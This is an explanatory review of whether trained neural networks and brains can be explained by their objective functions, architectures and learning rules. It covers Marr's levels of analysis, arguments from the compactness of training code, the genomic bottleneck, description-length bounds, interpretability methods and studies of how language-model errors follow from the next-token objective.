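# Explaining trained networks by their objectives, architectures and learning rules

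## The proposal and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers write a training program to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. It starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network performs well at some task. The large language models behind chatbots are networks of this kind, and neuroscientists use similar networks as models of the brain. To explain what a trained network does, a researcher can look inside it for the parts that produce the behaviour. The researcher can also appeal to what the network was trained to do, how it is built and how its weights changed during training. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), written by some thirty neuroscientists and AI researchers, argued that brain science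 should put much more of its effort into explanations that start from learning.

Part of the appeal is that the code needed to train a network is much shorter than the list of its weights. *nanoGPT*, a small open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training loop takes about 300 lines of Python, and the definition of the network takes about 300 more. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. The largest has 1.56 billion, and the same 300 lines define it, with 48 layers instead of 12 and a couple of other settings changed. These files use a large software library, but Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, fitted the whole procedure into 200 lines without one, and described everything beyond them as "just efficiency". The software developer Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that Karpathy's imitation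 of the complete ChatGPT pipeline, which produces a usable chatbot and includes a web page, has around 8,000 lines. That is still very little text compared with a billion weights, although none of these counts includes the training data.

### Weights, gradients and transformers

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

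$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

A common choice of $f$ sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the brain, the closest equivalent to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons.

Training tries to improve a number called the objective function, or the loss if lower is better. For a language model, the training program computes this number from text, which it first cuts into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own index number. The documentation of *minGPT*, an earlier program of Karpathy's, explains that the model takes in a sequence of indices and outputs a probability for every possible next index. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss at one point in the text is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of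 one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The simplest learning rule, gradient descent, moves every weight a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. The program repeats this step on many batches of text, usually with refinements to the rule. Engineers call this long first stage pretraining. Commercial models then go through post-training, in which they learn from, for example, human preferences or answers that a program can check.

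Nearly all large language models share an architecture, the transformer. It keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer adds something to these lists. Some of the additions come from feed-forward blocks, which work on one token at a time. The others come from attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token so far, and scores how well the query matches each key. It converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, then uses them to blend a third set of numbers, the "values", into the current token's list. This lets the model use information about a word twenty tokens back when it predicts the next token. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. The code creates these heads and specifies their arithmetic, but it doesn't specify which tokens a particular head will score highly.

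### The classical programme and its counterpart in AI

Systems neuroscience studies how groups of neurons produce perception, thought and movement. In the classical approach, as Richards and colleagues describe it, researchers record neurons' activity, develop a theory of what each neuron computes, and then work out how the circuit combines these computations. This approach developed when physiologists could record only a few neurons at a time.

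Neuroscientists have successfully explained some circuits by working out what each main type of cell does. Central pattern generators are circuits that produce the rhythm of walking or swimming. In one simple model, two groups of neurons inhibit each other, so that the muscles bending a limb and the muscles straightening it take turns. The vestibulo-ocular reflex keeps the gaze steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head, and its most direct path from the inner ear to the eye muscles has only three neurons. In the retina, some cells fire for motion in one direction but barely respond to motion in the opposite direction, and physiologists know which neighbouring cells inhibit them. Each of these circuits has a fairly clear purpose, and the job of each main cell type can be described in a sentence.

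Richards and colleagues doubt that this will scale to the neocortex or the hippocampus, large structures that serve many functions at once. Researchers there often find neurons whose responses resist any short summary. In monkeys that are memorising pairs of pictures, for instance, many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of picture and task, so that a sentence beginning "this cell detects" has no good ending. (Two of the paper's authors, Lillicrap and Kording, argued separately that a trained network may have no compact description of what it computes.)

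This argument rests on a disappointing record, but the record is mixed. The neuroscientist Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, points to discoveries that people made by looking at data, without a theory that had predicted them. One of his examples is grid cells, which lie in the cortex next to the hippocampus and fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about. Grid cells do have a short description, but describing where a cell fires doesn't explain how the animal came to have such cells. The 2019 proposal addresses that question.

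Mechanistic interpretability is AI's version of the classical programme. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list its main assumptions. The basic unit of analysis is the feature, a meaningful internal representation such as a detector for ears in an image model or for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model. Weights connect features into circuits, and the same features and circuits recur across models.

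A language model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is". This example helps separate several claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the model gets such sentences right. Another is that it locates the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match. A third is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject. A circuit explanation links the procedure to the parts of the model that carry it out. For example, an attention head in the fifth layer might attend from "cabinet" back to "keys" and copy forward the information that the subject is plural, and a later feed-forward block might raise the probability of "are". Researchers can test this explanation by replacing the head's output with what it produced on "The key to the cabinet". If the explanation is right, the model should switch to "is".

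Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that a mechanistic explanation must give the relevant parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Many published studies stop once they have located a part that affects the behaviour. This proved inadequate in work on factual recall, where researchers located the blocks of a GPT model that carry a fact but could not reliably edit the fact by intervening on those blocks.

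### The three components

Richards and colleagues start from the way engineers work. Nobody who designs a network specifies what its individual units will compute. The designer specifies three other things:

- The objective function measures how well the network performs its task. Learning is the search for weights that make this number as high, or as low, as possible.
- The learning rule is a recipe for updating the weights. It can improve the objective even if it does not explicitly follow the gradient.
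- The architecture is the arrangement of the units. It determines how information flows, and which computations the network can or cannot learn.

The definition of a learning rule includes rules that tend to improve the objective without following a gradient. This matters for brains, because nobody has established that synapses follow one.

Their central claim is that these components can explain how neural responses emerge, even if nobody summarises what each neuron computes. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, choosing the right verb lowers the loss on many sentences, attention lets the network fetch information from a distant noun, and gradient descent strengthens whatever weights do this. This is a training-level explanation, which appeals to the training recipe (the objective, architecture, learning rule, data and starting weights). It applies equally to any network with the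 same recipe, including those nobody has examined. But we can't tell from it whether the attention head that fetches the information is in the fifth layer or the ninth.

The explanation also includes inductive bias, which is a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Any finite set of examples fits many rules. The sequence 2, 4, 6 might continue with 8, but a cubic curve through the same points continues with 97. A learner that settles on 8 has an inductive bias. In a network, this bias can come from the architecture and the learning rule. Without it, we could infer nothing about new cases from good performance on the training examples.

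Richards and colleagues write that bottom-up work, such as recording neurons, must continue. Their own framework seems to need it. An engineer can read a network's loss function in the code, but a neuroscientist has to infer a brain's objectives, if it has any, from anatomy, activity and behaviour.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) had set out much of this three years earlier in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. They proposed that the brain optimises cost functions (another name for objectives), that these differ between brain areas and change during development, and that the optimising happens inside a structure already suited to the problems an animal faces. On their account, a brain area for faces might first train on a crude cue, such as two dots above a line, and only later learn to tell expressions apart. They saw that "the brain optimises something" could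 easily be an empty claim, since physicists can describe the motion of any object as minimising a quantity. So they claimed more specifically that the brain has powerful mechanisms for credit assignment (working out how each connection should change to improve the objective), and that it also has mechanisms, shaped by evolution, that specify which cost functions its networks optimise.

Wayne and Kording later co-authored the 2019 paper, which turned hypotheses about the brain into a recommendation about how to explain it. The paper grew out of a workshop in Barbados in February 2019. One co-author's laboratory recalls "heated discussions" there between people with very different views, which may partly explain why the paper offers a framework and does not commit to any one objective or learning rule for the brain. It has more than 600 citations in the Scopus database. Some later users have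 amended the framework. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), a paper on altered states of consciousness, adds training data as a fourth design dimension.

### Levels of explanation

Several accounts of one system can all be true because they answer different questions, and these are called levels of explanation. The best-known scheme in brain science is David Marr's, set out in *Vision* (1982). Marr and colleagues illustrate it with a cash register. The computational level describes what the register does, which is add. The algorithmic level describes how it adds. For example, the register might represent prices as decimal digits, add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum reaches ten. The implementation level describes the hardware, such as gears or a silicon chip. Marr thought that the levels were only loosely coupled and that an algorithm is easier to understand from the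 problem it solves than from the hardware it runs on.

The three components fit this scheme badly. The objective seems to belong at the top, the computational level, but that level concerns the problem that the finished system solves. A language model makes verbs agree, adds numbers and translates, while its pretraining objective measures only the probability it gives to the next token. The architecture belongs to two levels, since an attention head is both a step in a procedure and a piece of the machinery. The learning rule describes nothing that the network does after training.

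Researchers also disagree about where to place objectives, architectures and learning rules among the three levels. He and colleagues put questions about a system's objectives and learning rules at the computational level. Pillow thinks that learning algorithms applied to large datasets do not fit neatly at any level, and that a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, could belong at any of the three, depending on how one frames the problem.

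More recently, neuroscientists have split between the Sherringtonian view, which explains cognition by specific neurons and their connections, and the Hopfieldian view, which explains it by the activity of whole populations of neurons moving through an abstract space. The 2019 proposal differs from both because it describes how the system is made rather than the finished system.

Tomaso Poggio, who had worked out the levels with Marr in the 1970s, later found it surprising that they had left out learning. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) placed learning above computation, and evolution above learning. One could even argue, he wrote, that a description of the learning algorithms and their prior assumptions is "deeper and more useful" than a description of what is actually learned. His evidence was that engineers who know how to train a machine to recognise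 objects can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithm the machine ends up using. This shows that one can build a thing without understanding how it works, which is a weaker claim than that the building instructions explain it. Poggio noted that some researchers did consider learning a sufficient explanation. He thought they were nearly right, but held that full understanding requires every level. He was not thinking of today's networks, since he wrote in the same note that deep learning was probably "just a distraction".

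Two colleagues objected, and Poggio printed their remarks. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was anything more than one particular learning algorithm, and could not see how anyone would give a complete description of a complex system at the "learning" level. He thought that adding such levels would radically change what "level" means. Keith Nishihara suggested instead that learning has its own computational theory, algorithm and mechanism, alongside those of vision. The 2019 components fit better in Nishihara's scheme than at the top of Poggio's hierarchy. The objective function would define the problem that learning solves, and the learning rule would be the algorithm for solving it. The architecture is harder to place, because the network keeps it after training and it shapes both how the network learns and how it runs.

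## The argument from compactness

The case for explaining networks by their training rests largely on how short the training code is. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that people need a short description of a system to understand it. Practitioners understand the training code well enough to teach it and adapt it to new problems. Researchers can inspect every trained weight, but they have no short description of the weights of a network that does something complicated. So for now, anyone who wants to understand the network should study the code that produced it.

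The premise that understanding requires brevity rests mostly on how practitioners feel about their own understanding, as Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge. They allow that other intelligent beings might reason well about systems with no short description. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, point out that philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to be understandable, and that scientists find ideas more intelligible as they get used to them.

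Lillicrap and Kording also have a practical reason for preferring the code. Someone who receives a trained image classifier without knowing how it was trained can do little with it except classify images. Someone who knows the loss, the architecture and the learning rule can build variants for other tasks. This is a good reason to value the code, but it concerns building new networks more than understanding the one already trained. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding when it lets people predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network or improving its design. The 100 lines of code help a great deal with design, but they are almost no help in predicting how this network will classify a particular photograph.

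### Tic-tac-toe, Go and gases

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are around $10^{1600}$ reasonably probable Go games (800 moves with 100 options each), so knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves $5 \times 10^{1599}$. They also describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, which means that the rules left out of any short list of the most important ones still matter a lot.

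The number of possible games is weak evidence for this. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and the number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger. Yet perfect play can be described in one sentence: whenever possible, a player should leave heaps whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. Better evidence is that people have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, mostly without success.

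Lillicrap and Kording argue that much everyday knowledge does not follow from general principles. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. People recognise about 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording guess that people know more than a few bytes about each, and possibly megabytes. The total would then be anywhere from a few hundred kilobytes, the length of a short book, to tens of gigabytes. Trained networks were also hard to shrink. By 2019 researchers could not readily get networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people still could not read the shrunken networks.

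One reply is that brains and trained networks may have summary variables, as a gas does. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict much of what a gas will do, even though nobody can list the positions of all its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording answer that this works because a gas's atoms are identical and interchangeable and soon lose any trace of past events, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of events since the animal's birth. They accept that rough summaries can be useful, for example in predicting eye movements, but they think that no compact model could perform a task whose environment has no compact description.

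This last point holds for artificial networks as well as brains, since any system with knowledge of balloons has to store it somewhere. But the point only rules out short descriptions that could replace the network. An account of how a network stores and retrieves facts can leave out the facts themselves, just as a description of how a library shelves its books can leave out their contents.

### The genome as source code

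Lillicrap and Kording apply the argument to brains, with the genome in place of the training code. Human DNA holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or about 750 megabytes. Much of it is redundant or non-coding, and most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably have little to do with the brain. If what an animal learns is as messy as its surroundings, then the part with a manageable description is what it inherits: its anatomy, its cell types and the rules by which its synapses change. So they want neuroscientists to ask how the brain "learns to work" rather than how it works.

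A mammal's genome is far too small to list the connections in its brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumed $10^{11}$ neurons with a thousand connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so listing all $10^{14}$ connections would take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome could easily list every connection. A mammal's genome has to encode rules for growing the wiring instead, and Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

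Zador draws a different lesson from these numbers, arguing that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Evolution has extracted regularities from the lives of many ancestors, so training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and learning together. On this view the genome also encodes specifics, such as the rat's aversion to fox urine, which weakens the analogy with training code. The genome's 750 megabytes is also small only compared with the wiring diagram, since a training program usually takes up less than one megabyte.

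Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small "genome" can specify a working network. Their genome was a neural network that took the binary labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. With about 2,000 parameters, it generated the 600,000 weights of a larger network for recognising handwritten digits. That network classified 94% of test digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for one trained in the ordinary way. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

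These results show that some networks perform well and have a much shorter description than their list of weights. They don't show that ordinary training produces such networks, because the procedure alternated between training the large network and refitting it to the small one. The short description is itself a neural network, and its 2,000 weights are no easier to read than the original weights.

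Later work found similar advantages in recurrent networks. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks generated by a smaller network performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far more compressible. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact set of developmental rules had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and the random networks' weights followed a different distribution from those of the grown networks. Changes to the connections during a network's lifetime helped it adapt, but the inherited wiring mattered most, which fits Zador's emphasis better than Lillicrap and Kording's.

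### Counting the training data

For artificial networks, a simple bound tests the claim that the recipe is the short description. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If training is deterministic, a computer with the code, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements) can rebuild the weights exactly. Therefore

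$$K(\text{weights}) \le |\text{code}| + |\text{data}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the programming language. Large training runs often fail to repeat exactly, because processors may add up numbers in a different order each time, so a complete recipe would have to fix that order too.

Consider a language model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

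| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | | under 1 MB |
| Random seed | | a few bytes |
| Weights | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |
| Training data | 15 trillion × about 4 bytes | 60 TB |

The code is tiny, but the code and data together are 3,750 times as long as the weights. The bound is true but useless here, because listing the weights gives a much shorter description.

Compressing the data doesn't change this. In one method, prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with identical copies of the untrained model. The sender encodes each batch of text using the model's current predictions, so that predictable tokens take few bits, and both sides then train on the batch. The receiver ends up with the data and the trained model. An average loss of 2 corresponds to 2.9 bits per token, which would compress the 60 terabytes to about 5.4, still some 340 times the size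 of the weights. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Requential Coding* that, for transformers with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, the prequential code was also longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each.

Most of those bits record accidents of the text that the model never absorbs. Qiu and colleagues avoid paying for them by training a "student" model on text that it generates itself. At each step the student produces candidate batches with a pseudorandom number generator that the receiver can copy. A "teacher", which has learned from real text, selects one of them, and the student trains on it. The code records only the index numbers of the selected batches, at a cost of roughly

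$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t) \text{ bits}$$

per step, a measure of how far the teacher's predictions $Q_t$ differ from the student's predictions $P_t$. This gave codes of close to one bit per weight for language models that had about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At that rate 8 billion weights would take one gigabyte, although the model in the table has almost 1,900 tokens per weight and would need more. At a fixed level of performance, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

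A training run can also limit the complexity of the resulting network even if no one constructs such a code. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers, assuming that the receiver already has the images and needs only their labels. They compared the number of bits needed to send the labels prequentially with the number needed to encode them using the finished network. For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, they proved that the expected difference is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, given the images and the training procedure.

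These results undermine the idea that 16 gigabytes of weights must contain 16 gigabytes of complexity. But they don't supply the kind of short description Lillicrap and Kording had in mind, because people can't understand a gigabyte of index numbers, which is also still a thousand times longer than the training code.

Lillicrap and Kording partly anticipated the difficulty with the data. They divide a trained system into compact principles and incompressible data, and observe that the papers introducing AlphaGo and the image classifier AlexNet do the same, pointing to the data and explaining the architecture, loss and learning rule in full. On this reading, the code is a short description of how data turn into a network. This description is useful and covers every network the code could produce, but it can't explain why a network trained on English differs from one trained on chess games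 if the same code produced both.

### Short descriptions that take a long time to unfold

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used no outside data and learned entirely by playing against itself. The rules of the game, the training code and the seed would therefore be enough to rebuild its weights, which take up megabytes. By Kolmogorov's measure, then, a strong Go player has a very compact description, although Lillicrap and Kording used Go as their example of a skill with no known compact description. Zador gives finding the network that plays as well as possible, given the rules of Go, as an example of a simple rule for wiring a network, but nobody could learn to play well by reading that rule.

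Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the assumption of unlimited computing power. They consider an observer who can only use programs that finish within a time limit $T$. This observer's best program $P^*$ for some data $X$ minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call the length of $P^*$ the "epiplexity" of the data, meaning the amount of structure that this observer can extract from it. If the time limit is tight, the best program may be much longer than the one that generated the data.

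Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to a rule that fits in a few lines. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times. An observer without that power has to learn a catalogue of the blocks, oscillators and moving "gliders" that form on the grid and what happens when they collide, which is longer than the rule but much quicker to use.

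Finzi and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off when they trained transformers on a simpler, one-dimensional system of this kind. Models that predicted the final state directly seemed to learn more and more structure with more computation. Above a certain amount, models that worked through the intermediate states suddenly did better, and the estimated length of the best description dropped sharply. The researchers think these models had probably learned the simple rule itself. They expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

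A training script resembles the rule of the Game of Life. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and running it takes about $2N$ per token. For the model in the table, that is $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations for training and $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ for each token it reads or writes. Working out a single prediction from the script therefore takes about 45 trillion times as much computation as working it out from the weights. A processor that performed $10^{15}$ operations per second would need 23 years for the training run. A list of the model's circuits would be more like the catalogue of gliders. It would be longer than the script, but it might help someone predict the model's response to a new input without a training run.

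The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that the only way to learn the outcome of many processes is to carry out every step, a property he calls computational irreducibility. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he trained very simple systems to see what learning produces. One was a grid in which each cell followed one of two rules. He randomly changed the rule of one cell at a time, kept the changes that did no harm, and continued until a pattern survived for exactly 50 steps. A person can solve this problem by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place. The random search usually missed that solution and found intricate ones that happened to work and that differed from run to run. Wolfram concludes that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

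This conclusion is at least as much a problem for circuit explanations as for training-level ones, since Wolfram is mainly discussing what trained systems compute. But training is also a long computation, and its detailed outcome may have no shortcut either. His evidence is suggestive at best. The systems were tiny, most of them learned by random mutation instead of gradient descent, and he judged them largely by how complicated they looked in pictures, where he could have missed a mechanism that was there.

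Wolfram also holds that every irreducible process contains "pockets" of reducibility, where simple laws apply, and he mentions the smooth training curves of large systems as a possible case. Researchers have formulas that relate a language model's loss to its number of weights and training tokens, so they can forecast roughly how well a large model will predict text before they train it. Forecasting which attention heads will carry out the computation is much harder, and the few attempts to derive circuits from training concern far simpler networks.

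### What researchers can now read

In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody familiar with the available methods would claim to understand AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2 well. The methods have improved considerably since then. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using an algorithm based on Fourier transforms. Researchers had not expected this algorithm and understood it only after analyzing the network's internals.

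Single neurons and attention heads in large models often respond to several unrelated things, so looking for one meaning per neuron usually fails, and researchers needed a different unit of description. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have recognisable meanings, so a network can have readable features even if its neurons have no short description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method had reached models with billions of weights by the middle of 2024.

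Researchers can still explain only part of how trained networks work. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and reported that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, and they added that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Barez and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and what is known about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The claim that trained networks are hard to describe now depends on how much of a network, and which behaviours, researchers can describe.

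Readable descriptions may also be very long. A dictionary of ten million features with ten-word labels would contain a hundred million words, not counting any description of how the features interact. One would expect roughly this if the rules inside a language model are as heavy-tailed as Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of Go are. A researcher could understand many individual behaviours and still have no short account of the whole model.

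Lillicrap and Kording conceded that an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks might exist, but said that engineers should then be able to use it to write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without training one. Such languages exist for small computations. Finzi and colleagues used RASP-L, a language whose programs correspond to operations that a transformer can perform, to write by hand how a transformer could compute the successive states of a cellular automaton. Nobody has yet written a strong Go player or a large language model this way.

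## What the objective explains

The objective of a language model takes up one line of code in *nanoGPT*, and a short calculation shows which predictions would minimize the loss. No other part of the training recipe lets us say as precisely what a perfectly trained network would do. The objective is therefore a good place to test how much we can explain about a network from how it was trained.

### The next-token loss and its minimum

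Let the context $c$ be the text so far. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the frequency with which token $x$ really follows that context in text of the kind used for training, and let $q(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss in this context has two parts:

$$-\sum_x p \log q \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p \log p}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p \log \frac{p}{q}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

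The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can lower it. The divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from the true frequencies. It is never negative, because $\log z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, and therefore

$$-\sum_x p \log \frac{p}{q} = \sum_x p \log \frac{q}{p} \;\le\; \sum_x p\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right) = \sum_x q - \sum_x p = 0$$

The divergence is zero only if $q = p$ for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the true conditional distribution.

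Suppose that writers continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" 70% of the time and "were" 30% of the time. The entropy is 0.61. An overconfident model that gives "are" a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.39, which is higher than the 0.69 of a model that has no preference and gives each word 50%.

This minimum explains some general features of pretrained models. A model with no further training may respond to a question with more questions, because exam papers and quizzes list one question after another. If most texts attribute a quotation to the wrong author, the best predictor of those texts will repeat the mistake. But the minimum doesn't explain how a network computes its predictions, since any two networks with the same outputs have the same loss. Real networks also don't reach the minimum, and the formula doesn't describe how their predictions differ from the best ones.

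### Predicting mistakes from the objective

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used the training objective of large language models to predict which mistakes they would make. It compares these mistakes to human back pain, which can come from walking on two legs with a body that evolved for walking on four. Language models learned to predict internet text, and people now use them to decode ciphers and count words, so one might expect their training to cause mistakes on these tasks.

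*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places this approach at Marr's computational level, because the training objective defines the problem and people understand that objective well. But Marr was concerned with the problem that the finished system solves, and the predictions about mistakes rely on that problem being different from the one posed in training.

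The argument starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \; P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well an output accounts for the input. The second, the prior, measures how common the output is in general. A simple cipher has only one correct decoding, so the likelihood is zero for every other answer and the prior should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the likelihood, so some wrong answers get a value slightly above zero, and the prior then favours the common ones.

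For example, suppose that the network's reading of the input favours the right answer over a rival by 0.9 to 0.1, but the rival is 100 times as common. The right answer then gets a probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100} = \frac{0.9}{10.9} \approx 8\%$$

If the network read the input more accurately, at 0.999 to 0.001, the right answer would get 91%. The right answer wins only if the evidence favours it by more than the rival's advantage of 100 to 1.

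In *Embers of Autoregression*, the longer first version of this work, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expect only that models will behave somewhat like a system that computes a prior and a likelihood. They don't claim that models actually compute them.

The argument only works if the network is imperfect. A network that reached the minimum of the loss would decode ciphers as well as the people whose ciphers appear in its training text. The predicted mistakes therefore come from both the objective and incomplete learning, and how far learning falls short depends on the rest of the recipe. The mistakes don't depend on autoregression, which means predicting one token at a time. McCoy and colleagues note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a word sequence is.

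### What happened in GPT-4

The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on eleven tasks. To vary how likely the right answer was, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. For example, they changed "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" to "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" before shuffling it.

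GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

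The models' mistakes also fit the argument. In one encoded sentence, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In tests of this kind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. When GPT-4 could not decode an unusual cipher, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. One would expect this if the input provided almost no information and the prior determined the answer.

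GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the cipher's shift, which is the number of places it moves every letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common on the web, and under 3% with any other shift. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this as well, but it depends more on the training data than on the objective. They also predicted that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the output, and on most tasks the input's probability made little or no difference. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, where a model has to have seen the birthday for that particular name.

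These are successes for a training-level explanation. The researchers derived the predictions from public facts about training, without examining any weights, and many of the effects were large.

### Newer models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and further training rewards it for reaching correct answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

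Task rarity had a weaker effect. On forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, although it used far more tokens on the second version. On an easy sorting task, it did about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when all the words began with the same letter, it did clearly better in alphabetical order.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on reasoning and the remaining bias to pretraining. This is plausible, but it is hard to refute because it can explain both improvement and remaining bias, and they don't derive how much of each to expect.

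The strongest recent models now count 29 items as reliably as 30. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items. Each model whose limit they could measure counted correctly up to some number of items, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's limit was 317, well above 30.

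Past the limit, many wrong answers are round numbers that have little to do with the true count, which fits the argument from common outputs. Other mistakes don't fit it. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 mistakes, and it often made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words. In ordinary text, 237 is not much more common than 337, so the frequency of the answer can't explain an error of exactly 100. In 77 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

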